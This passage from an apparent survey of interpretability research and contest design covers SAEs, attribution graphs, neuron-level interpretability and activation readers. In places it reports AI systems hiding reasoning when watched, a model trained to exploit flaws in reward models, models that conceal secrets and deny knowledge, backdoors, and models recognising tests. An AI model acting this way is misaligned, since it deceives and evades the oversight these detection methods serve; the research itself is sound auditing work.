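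*Do we need sparsity afterall?* applied gradient estimates to single neurons in a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. The estimates identified important neurons well, and changing about five neurons in a late layer was sometimes enough to reverse the model's decision. The estimates were too high for larger groups, because the effects of many simultaneous changes do not add up. This mostly affected behaviours that involve many neurons, such as refusing unsafe requests. A solver could therefore use gradients to choose candidates and then patch them exactly, which is practical even on a very large model. The solver would still miss any part whose gradient was close to zero.

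Reasoning models are hard to analyze by patching, even with gradients. If a model with 1,024 heads writes 20,000 tokens before it answers, there are about 20 million places to patch. A patch near the beginning may change one word and lead the model to write a different solution, so researchers have to generate many complete solutions to measure the effect on the final answer. A gradient cannot pass through the choice of a word, so attribution patching explains one step of the reasoning at a time. MIB avoids this problem by using tasks that call for an immediate answer, but its results are therefore weak evidence about the models in the AIMO contest.

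Reading what a model writes takes much less work than analyzing its internals, but it is not a reliable substitute. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that models can be selective about what they write down when they suspect they are being watched, and that they increasingly do the work without writing it down.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Patching can show that an activation matters without showing what it represents. SAEs are supposed to show what it represents, but they take a lot of computing resources because their dictionaries are so large. The smaller Llama 3.1 represents each token with 4,096 numbers. An SAE with 131,072 features needs one set of weights to detect the features and another to rebuild the activations, for a total of 2 × 4,096 × 131,072, or about 1.1 billion weights. Covering all 32 layers would take 34 billion weights,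 more than four times as many as the model has.

Solvers can often avoid this expense by using published SAEs. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of models, lists SAEs for many open models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Developers have also trained SAEs on closed models. In 2024, Anthropic used them to find millions of features in Claude Sonnet, then its mid-sized model. *i am the golden gate bridge* describes features that respond to the same concept in different languages and in both text and images.

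SAEs therefore run on large models, but the results have several weaknesses. An SAE never rebuilds the activations exactly, and the part it leaves out has no labels. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured the effect in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) by inserting an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4. The altered model predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation used to train GPT-4. Understanding all 16 million features would not explain that difference in performance.

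The features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds also depend partly on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs from different random starting points on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and only about 30% of the features reappeared. Two honest solvers could therefore describe the same layer in largely different terms.

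SAEs may find plausible features even in transformers with random weights because the input text already has the kind of structure SAEs detect, and random weights mostly preserve it. The usual overall scores often don't show whether an SAE has found anything the network learned in training.

Simple probes have also beaten SAEs at practical tasks. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a probe on raw activations detected harmful requests almost perfectly, even kinds of requests that were missing from its training data. Probes on SAE features did clearly worse on those unfamiliar requests, and the team lowered the priority of further SAE research. MIB found a similar gap between SAE features and raw dimensions. However, a probe needs labelled examples of the property it should detect, and an auditor who does not know what is wrong with a model has none. SAE features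 can suggest what to look for, as they did for one of the AuditBench models.

*the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions a more basic assumption, made by many researchers, that a large enough catalogue of features would describe a model completely. The essay points out that a model might well be made of such features without most of them matching any concept that people can interpret.

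Even a good catalogue of features does not explain how one feature leads to another. Researchers developed transcoders to trace these connections. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it takes the input of a neuron block and predicts the block's output, using a small number of features in between. A researcher can then calculate from the weights how much each feature contributes to the features of later transcoders. Transcoders take about as much compute as SAEs and make errors of their own. A transcoder can also produce the right output through a different calculation from the one the block performs.

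### Attribution graphs

Anthropic used transcoders in 2025 to trace how a model gets from a prompt to the next token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) applied the technique to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models. To build an attribution graph, the researchers took these steps:

1. They replaced the neuron blocks with transcoders whose features can contribute to every later layer.
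2. They ran the prompt and added a correction wherever the transcoders' output differed from the original model's.
3. They fixed the attention patterns at the values they had on that prompt, so that the effects of the features on one another simply add up.
4. They calculated every feature's contribution to later features and to the answer, and removed the weak ones.
5. They tested the remaining graph by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

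For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph shows features for Texas between those for Dallas and the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. In O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*, Anthropic's Emmanuel Ameisen says the company's work inside models has also shown that a language model, although it produces one token at a time, often settles on what comes several tokens later and chooses the next token accordingly.

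The researchers said that the graphs gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even a successful graph covers only a small part of the model's mechanism. Because the researchers fixed the attention patterns, the graphs do not show why a head attends to one token rather than another. In the list-sorting network from McDougall's October 2023 puzzle, that choice is central to the algorithm. The corrections in the second step are also unexplained, and a graph for one prompt may not apply to another.

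A success rate of a quarter is low for a contest in which solvers have to judge every case. If an AIMO entrant's method produced an insight in a quarter of cases, always gave the right verdict in those, and guessed in the rest, its expected score would be 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%. That is below the 69% scored by the organisers' simple baseline based on confidence. The method would look much better in a contest that let entrants choose their own prompts, but they could then choose cases that suited their methods, which is the streetlight problem Casper described.

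### Could larger models be easier to interpret?

Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed impossible to understand. In a small language model that Anthropic studied in 2023, for instance, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and superposition became the leading explanation for them.

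Early attempts to label neurons automatically suggested that the task gets harder as models grow. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and then predicted the neuron's activations from that explanation. The researchers scored how well the predictions matched the real activations. Only a little over 1,000 neurons scored 0.8 or more, and the method did worse on larger models.

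But very small networks can also be hard to interpret. Anthropic researchers had found the neurons of small digit classifiers inscrutable, which raised the possibility that larger models are easier to interpret. Each neuron in a small network has to serve many purposes, and neurons could be more specialized in a larger one.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this is what happens. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and co-wrote some of the papers that first presented neurons as polysemantic. He went back to InceptionV1, an old image classifier with a well-known neuron that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. It also responds to the corner of a pool table, and round shapes suppress it. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black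 Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay two weeks later to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

Cammarata also trained improved versions of the classifier across a 300-fold range of sizes. Changing the architecture, while keeping the size and training data the same, made at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. Earlier researchers had understood almost none of them. By his account, the smaller versions were still interpretable, but their concepts were coarser. One neuron might respond to cars in general, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. This is evidence that extra size can make neurons more specific, but poor architecture seems to have caused most of the original difficulty in interpreting them.

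He explains neurons that still seem to do several things by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires new uses that grow out of its old ones as training continues. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The final mixture looks arbitrary to anyone who has not seen how it developed.

### What the 90% figure means

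For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. Neurons in such a model can activate positively or negatively, and he counts each sign, or pole, separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

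These percentages depend on choices such as how weak an activation can be before it no longer counts, and whether closely related idioms in two languages are one thing or two. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The auditing tool also used only the text before an activation, so it listed some uses of that neuron as unrelated when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. Cammarata examined smaller samples more closely and found that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, judging by their strong activations. He warns against treating any single score as precise.

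He contrasts the 90% with about 1.7% from the OpenAI project he started, but the two figures are not comparable. The older one came from a different model and from explanations written by GPT-4, which were worse than those written by people. Those explanations also had to predict a neuron's activations, not just identify one main job. Counting poles separately also raises the newer figure, because a neuron with a different meaning for each sign counts as two clean poles.

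A better comparison uses the same model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata re-examined 500 random neurons in GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. The network had not changed, and sampling error on 500 neurons is only about 4 percentage points either way, so most of the rise from 1.7% must come from better tools and a different standard. Model size might explain the remaining gap between 70% and 90%, but the two models also differ in design and training.

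Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose and that several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes him as saying the work is "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay, shows why the standard matters with an invented neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and warships. The common theme is that Italy produces them all. A resourceful reader could find a theme for almost any list, so a theme needs testing on text the reader has not yet seen.

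### Predicting neurons

Goodfire ran tests of this kind in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a layer contains many blocks of neurons, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for any one token.

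The researchers first switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts for every token. The loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results by function. Most neurons had a single function or one that dominated the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second use related to tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are truly polysemantic, meaning that they have several unrelated functions.

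AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and the researchers tested these in several ways. Another model used the descriptions to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time. This test is easy, because even a vague description would distinguish a passage about Colorado from most other text. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage they considered repairable. The agents could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The last two results are better evidence than the first, since a wrong description would usually fail those tests. But they apply mainly to strong activations, and explaining rare or subtle behaviour may require the weak ones.

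Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at how neurons affect the output. They describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Someone who looked only at the inputs would call the neuron polysemantic, but its effect is the same in both cases. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a fact usually depends on many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to it.

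Knowing what each neuron does may still not explain the model. Nanda worries that researchers could understand some of what a neuron does with no guarantee that they have found everything. In his deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when a neuron for socks is also active. Labeling each neuron separately would not reveal this, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of neurons.

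### More neurons per answer

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and asked how many neurons each model must keep for every token if its loss is to rise by no more than 2.9%. In each of the four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number they needed still rose:

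| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

This helps to reconcile the two views about size. A larger model can have neurons that are easier to describe individually and still take more work to explain, because more of them contribute to each prediction. The counts are for preserving all of the model's predictions, and a circuit for one behaviour can be much smaller. inneratom-ai credits the research group Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be small and faithful.

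Mixture-of-experts models complicate the measurements. Neurons in an expert look unusually selective, but they only receive the tokens that the router sends them. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the grouping. inneratom-ai had not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. That model also has a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Counting it raises the share of active neurons they kept from 7.8% to about 18%, although 12% is enough if all the neurons are ranked together.

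The router also makes patching harder. If two prompts go to different experts, a neuron that is active on one prompt has no matching activation on the other. A patch in an early layer can change which experts a later layer uses, and gradients do not reflect such a switch until it happens. Many of the largest open models have this design, including the DeepSeek-V3 models in Jane Street's puzzles.

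Nobody outside the leading companies can check whether the findings hold for their best models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) regrets that the architectures are secret but thinks it reasonable to expect at least some of the work to transfer. Goodfire is counting on such transfer. In November, the company presented a training technique that uses probes to discourage cheating, which it had tested only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems. One of its researchers told Booth that larger models have cleaner representations.

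### What a solver could do with neurons

For contests, it matters more whether neurons help someone answer a question about the model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons with descriptions related to harm and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs had shown much the same weakness against probes. Neurons have the advantage that they require no extra training and leave no reconstruction error.

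The pair also compared each neuron in a model before and after additional training, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors. The training mostly reused functions that neurons already had, so descriptions of the original neurons remained useful. As in Jane Street's contest, the method requires the earlier version of the model.

### Models trained to be interpretable

Researchers can also train models that are easier to explain instead of trying to explain ordinary ones. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) present Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs. They first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and an automatic system that marked where these concepts occur in over a trillion tokens of text. During training, the model learned to predict the concepts as well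 as the text.

Steerling has an extra module between the transformer and the final layer. The module writes the transformer's result as a sum of known concepts, additional learned directions without human labels, and a remainder. Since the final layer is linear, the score of every possible token is also an exact sum:

score = contributions of known concepts + contributions of unlabelled directions + contribution of the remainder.

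If the concept "medicine" adds 2.1 to the score of the word "vet", "animals" adds 1.4 and everything else adds 0.3, the total score is 3.8. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives only an approximate breakdown of this kind. A user can also suppress a concept and see the effect directly.

Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the module, varying the amount of computation by a factor of a thousand. The module made the models slightly less efficient, but this penalty did not grow as computation increased. Interpretability scores improved with more computation, and larger models passed more of their predictions through the known concepts. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

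The researchers defined the interpretability scores themselves, and 8 billion parameters is still far below frontier size. The sum also begins only after the transformer's layers have run. It can show that "medicine" contributed to an answer, but not how those layers computed that medicine was relevant. An organiser could use Steerling for a contest with exact answers about concepts, but success would reveal little about models trained in the usual way.

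OpenAI has tried to simplify the layers themselves. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes small language models trained so that nearly all their weights are zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections. On simple programming tasks, such as choosing the right mark to close a quotation, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar quality, and the researchers could follow some of them completely. They estimated that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones with the same abilities, which rules out a frontier model of this kind for now.

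### Complete accounts or useful answers

Given this record, researchers disagree about whether they should still try to reverse engineer whole models. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had largely stopped trying. The team now starts from a practical problem, tries the simplest method first, and judges progress by performance on a measurable task. Partial understanding has been useful even on frontier models. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, Anthropic used a probe to look for signs that the model recognised it was being tested, and found them 8% to 17% of the time, without having to explain how the model reached that conclusion.

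Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the more ambitious goal in the same month. He thinks that knowledge of a mechanism is more likely to hold in untested situations, and that work on the sparse models is making steady progress towards explanations that are both simple and faithful. ARC reaches a similar position from its work on AlgZoo, where a network with 432 parameters still has no complete explanation. A probe that detects when a model recognises a test might fail if a later model represents the same thing differently, and its users might not notice. However, the complete explanations so far cover only models with very limited abilities, which is a difficulty for both Gao and ARC.

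Cammarata speculates that mapping a whole network might be easier than explaining one vague concept such as deception, because each neuron researchers understand makes its neighbours easier to understand, as in a crossword. Goodfire's neuron descriptions would be a start on such a map, but nobody has yet used one to explain a large model's behaviour from beginning to end.

An organiser who shares DeepMind's view would set a practical question about a large model, allow any method, and publish strong black-box and probe baselines for entrants to beat. The AIMO contest largely follows this design. An organiser who shares ARC's or Gao's view would choose a network small enough to explain completely, penalise whatever an entry leaves unexplained, and move to larger networks only after someone succeeds. If Cammarata is right, an organiser could apply the same standard to a large model immediately.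 Entrants would receive a random sample of neurons and predict their activations on new text, including weak activations and unusual combinations. The organisers could score the predictions automatically by running the model.

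## Models trained to read other models

A large model has too many neurons for people to describe by hand, so researchers use other models to write the descriptions. They have also trained models to answer questions about activations and to read weights directly. Each of these systems does one interpretability task, and a contest could let solvers use them as tools or even accept them as solvers.

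### Describing neurons in words

In OpenAI's 2023 project, GPT-4 explained neurons in GPT-2 XL without special training. To score each explanation, GPT-4 predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation alone, a step The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* calls simulation.

Suppose that a neuron responds strongly to cats and weakly to dogs. The table shows how two explanations might do on the sentence "The cat chased the dog":

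| Token | Real activation | Simulated from "animals" | Simulated from "cats" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| chased | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 2 | 10 | 0 |

The score is the correlation between the real activations a and the simulated activations s, where ā and s̄ are their averages:

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²).

This gives 60/√(48 × 120), or about 0.79, for "animals" and 60/√(48 × 80), or about 0.97, for "cats". "Animals" is too broad, but its score on this sentence is close to 0.8, a level that only about 1,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL reached. A passage about horses and sheep would expose the mistake, so the score depends heavily on the choice of text.

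Simulation also takes a lot of compute. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) introduce five less compute-intensive ways to score descriptions of SAE features in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. One of them, intervention scoring, changes a feature's activation and tests whether the effect on the model's output is easy to interpret. It can explain features that look meaningless from their inputs alone, much like the Llama neuron that promotes the word "John" in unrelated contexts.

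Transluce fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to describe neurons, and published its descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the descriptions are about as good as a human expert's on automated metrics, and inexpensive to produce. OpenAI had used its most capable model for the same job, so a small specialized model seems to be enough here. However, the comparison with human experts depends on the automated metrics, which can score vague descriptions too highly.

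### LatentQA

A neuron description covers one neuron over many inputs. An activation reader instead takes the activations from a single input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced a way to train such readers in 2024, called LatentQA. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes its training data as sets of an activation, a question and an answer. Researchers produce them as follows:

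1. A language model writes a prompt that gives the target model some property, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. It also writes a question about that property and the correct answer.
2. The target model processes the prompt, and the researchers save its activations from one layer.
3. The researchers insert these activations into a second model in place of words, add the question, and train the second model to give the answer.

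An earlier method, Patchscopes, inserts activations into a model without first training it to read them. The model has never been given activations from a middle layer in place of words, and the survey presents LatentQA's training as a remedy for this.

*Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from its published code and trained model. The paper gives no score for LatentQA because comparison with a broken baseline would have unfairly favored the paper's own method. Other groups have trained working readers on the LatentQA data, so the problem may be with the release rather than the idea.

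### Activation Oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tried to turn this narrow technique into a general one. An Activation Oracle starts as a copy of its target model. The researchers trained it on about a million examples of three kinds:

| Task | Examples | What the oracle has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Predict the tokens just before or after the ones that produced the activations |
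| Classification | 336,000 | Answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive |
| System prompts | 64,000 | Answer LatentQA's questions about the target's instructions |

The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers change the list of numbers h at that token to

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖,

where v is the target's activation and ‖ ‖ stands for the length of a vector. If h has length 10 and v has length 40, for example, they shrink v to length 10 before adding it. Activations from any layer therefore arrive at a suitable scale.

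Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles for Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. Training took about 10 hours on one H100 processor for Qwen and 90 H200 hours for Llama, which is less than 1% of the computing time an AIMO team can apply for.

They tested whether the oracles could uncover secrets deliberately given to other models. In one test, each of 20 versions of Gemma had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The researchers told each model to reveal its word, collected its activations while it gave a harmless reply, and asked the oracle for the word. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. In another test, Llama followed encoded instructions in its prompt and refused to reveal them. The oracle recovered 59% of the instructions, compared with 52% for the best earlier white-box method.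 It also beat the white-box methods on a set of models that had learned the user's gender and denied knowing it.

The strongest black-box method was much simpler. Researchers wrote the start of a user's message, such as "The secret is", and let the model finish it. The oracle matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three tasks. On the third, solvers would have done better without activations.

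The team also gave an oracle to an investigating agent that had to work out the subject of a model's additional training. The oracle received the difference between the activations of the original and retrained models. It typically helped the agent identify the subject, such as risky financial advice, and a correct identification earned 2 points out of 5. An existing white-box method did equally well, and both did slightly better than black-box investigation. Like several winning entries in trojan contests, this approach needs a copy of the original model.

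In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) blame some of the oracles' weaknesses on the LatentQA training data. Many of its questions are about prompt details that may be hard to find in the activations, so an oracle trained on them learns to guess. For their own data, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the target model's written reasoning into two parts. Claude then wrote a question about the second part that was hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from the target's activations on that text.

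This change raised the score on their collection of tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where guessing scores 0. The score rose to 0.435 when they also used five neighbouring layers, trained on text generated by the target model, and inserted activations more strongly. The answers became noticeably less vague, but Bauer and colleagues call the gains in ability marginal.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

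LatentQA needs a correct answer for every training question, but researchers rarely know what an activation contains. At Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training two models together, as described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The verbaliser receives one activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor then rebuilds the activation from the description alone. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have carried much of the activation's information.

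The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h is the real activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, h̄ is the average activation and E stands for an average over many activations. If guessing the average gives a squared error of 10 and the reconstructor's error is 3, the FVE is 0.7.

Both models start as copies of the target, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer under study. The researchers first train them on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, which gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. They then have the verbaliser generate descriptions, reward it for those that lead to accurate reconstructions, and train the reconstructor on the same descriptions. The final FVE is between 0.6 and 0.8. In some early runs without the summaries, the verbaliser produced garbled text even though reconstruction kept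 improving.

Anthropic has applied the method to models as large as Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of that model sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

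They also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the hidden objective from Anthropic's 2025 auditing game. This model had been trained on invented documents about an Oxford study of flaws in the systems that score AI answers, and it had learned to exploit those flaws. An investigating agent with the verbaliser could discover this objective without seeing the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. SAEs trained on the same general text did not reliably help.

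But when the agent could search the documents from the first stage of training, it usually found the study almost immediately, and the verbaliser added nothing. The verbaliser also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agent found. It mainly helped the agent connect a behaviour, such as adding chocolate to recipes, to its cause. The choice of layer also mattered. A verbaliser for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model described individual behaviours but never mentioned the flawed scoring systems.

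The method requires a lot of computation. The second stage of training for Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model, took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. A transcript of 10,000 tokens would require about 5 million tokens of description, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider much longer transcripts impractical. An AIMO entrant would therefore have to choose a few points in a model's reasoning to examine.

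### Reading the weights

A system that reads activations can miss a behaviour if the chosen input does not trigger it. Reading the weights instead removes the need to find the right input, but involves far more numbers.

Some systems only decide whether a network contains a backdoor. Their developers train many small networks, some clean and some with backdoors, then train a classifier to tell them apart. *Meta-Models* (Costarelli, Allen and Field, 2024) cites examples of such meta-networks from 2020. The classifier can use weight statistics or the networks' responses to specially designed inputs. IARPA's programme showed that weight statistics reveal less in large models. Training data is also a problem at that size, because every example is itself a trained network. Even AuditBench's 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model would be a small training set.

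A more ambitious system, described in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024), tries to recover the whole program. It is a transformer that takes the weights of a smaller, compiled transformer and writes out its RASP program. Tracr can compile as many programs as researchers generate, and the correct output for the decompiler is known in every case. The decompiler reaches what the paper calls "useful accuracy", but it has to be larger than the networks it reads. The paper concludes that reading modern large transformers will remain impossible unless the ratio of the decompiler's size to the network's size falls a great deal.

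Compiled weights are also unlike trained ones, so the paper proposes practising on compressed Tracr models. It also suggests easier tasks, such as detecting a backdoor or analysing one part of a transformer at a time. Neither proposal supplies examples the size of a language model, and Lindner and colleagues do not expect anyone to compile one.

General models have begun to read small sets of weights without a specially trained decompiler. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) describes a study, published at the start of November, in which Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab found that frontier models, particularly GPT-6 Astra, could interpret and modify a model's weights supplied as text. Willison repeated one of the examples with an open model of 27 billion parameters.

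Having a language model read the weights directly removes the need to build a decompiler for small networks, but size is still a limit. At one token per weight, an 8-billion-parameter model would take up 8 billion tokens, far more than a language model can read at once. ARC's 432-parameter network would fit easily. Researchers could test whether a trained decompiler still has any advantage by giving it and a language model the same compiled networks.

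### Answers that do not come from the activations

The most serious problem with activation readers is that they can give fluent answers that reveal little about the target's internal state. Suppose the target processes a sentence about the United States, and someone asks the reader to name the country's currency. The reader may answer "the dollar" because that information was present in the activations, or because it recovered only the words "United States" and supplied the rest from its own knowledge. In the second case, which researchers call text inversion, anyone with the original sentence could have given the same answer.

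Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested for this with facts that earlier studies had used to evaluate readers. They trained a Llama reader with 8 billion parameters on LatentQA and compared it with two alternatives. In one, an ordinary copy of Llama received the original text and no activations. In the other, a separate model first reconstructed the text from the activations, and ordinary Llama then answered from the reconstruction. The table gives the share of correct answers:

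| Fact | LatentQA reader | Original text only | Reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| A food's country | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| An athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| An athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| The company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| A star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

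The reader did better on athletes and worse on foods, but had no advantage overall. Success on these questions is therefore no evidence that the reader used the target's knowledge, though this doesn't prove that it ignored it. Li and colleagues then gave the reader and the target different knowledge. When the reader had knowledge that the target lacked, it made up answers from that knowledge. Reading a model from a different family also went badly. A Ministral reader trained on Llama's activations never got the currency right.

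A fair test therefore needs information that is in neither the input text nor the reader's own weights. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on invented biographies of 100 people, then collected activations from a prompt that contained only a name, such as "My name is Maria Silva". They asked an oracle to identify details such as the person's favourite food from those activations. The oracle was built from the original model, so it had not been trained on the biographies.

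The open-weight oracles were correct about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained copies, and the Claude oracle was correct 35% of the time. This is good evidence that the oracles can read information from activations that isn't in the text. The result is still modest, because the retrained models answered more than 80% of open-ended questions correctly when the researchers asked them directly.

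The secret-word test meets the same standard, since the oracle came from a version of Gemma that had never learned the word. Anthropic's audit doesn't meet it, because the verbaliser started as a copy of the model with the hidden objective, so its weights already contained the invented Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that training the verbaliser drew out this hidden knowledge. An auditor can use the clue wherever it came from, but the clue is weaker evidence that the verbaliser's description matches what was in a particular activation.

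### Checking a description

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tried the published oracles on several safety tasks and got little use out of them. The answers were often too vague to be wrong, and when the researchers asked for details, the oracles confidently made them up.

Part of the poor performance came from the scoring. Bauer and colleagues found that Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to almost any yes-or-no question. On a test for flattery, the original oracle was right only half the time. But it usually assigned "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct, with an AUROC of 0.83. An organiser who accepts only a yes or a no would miss this signal unless the entrant set a better threshold.

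Asking repeatedly also helps. On a secret-word task, an oracle was right 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues then took ten answers per case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. The oracle was right on 94.3% of these, but they made up only 19.4% of all cases, so it gave correct answers on about 18% of the full set. This method would suit a contest that penalizes wrong answers heavily, but not one like AIMO, where every case needs a verdict. Filtering by agreement also can't catch errors that the oracle makes consistently.

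Natural-language autoencoders allow other checks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model extract factual claims about the input text from the descriptions and compare them with that text. Many claims were false. One description of a passage on Korean history named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and true claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim before reconstruction usually increased the error more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

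These checks cover claims about the text, which a person can verify. Claims about what the model was planning or suspecting can't be checked this way, so the researchers test them by changing the model's activations. In one test, Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", and the description of an activation at the line break mentioned rabbits. The researchers rewrote the description to mention mice, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then ended the rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This supports the description of the plan, but the edited text also contained those words, which alone may have made them more likely.

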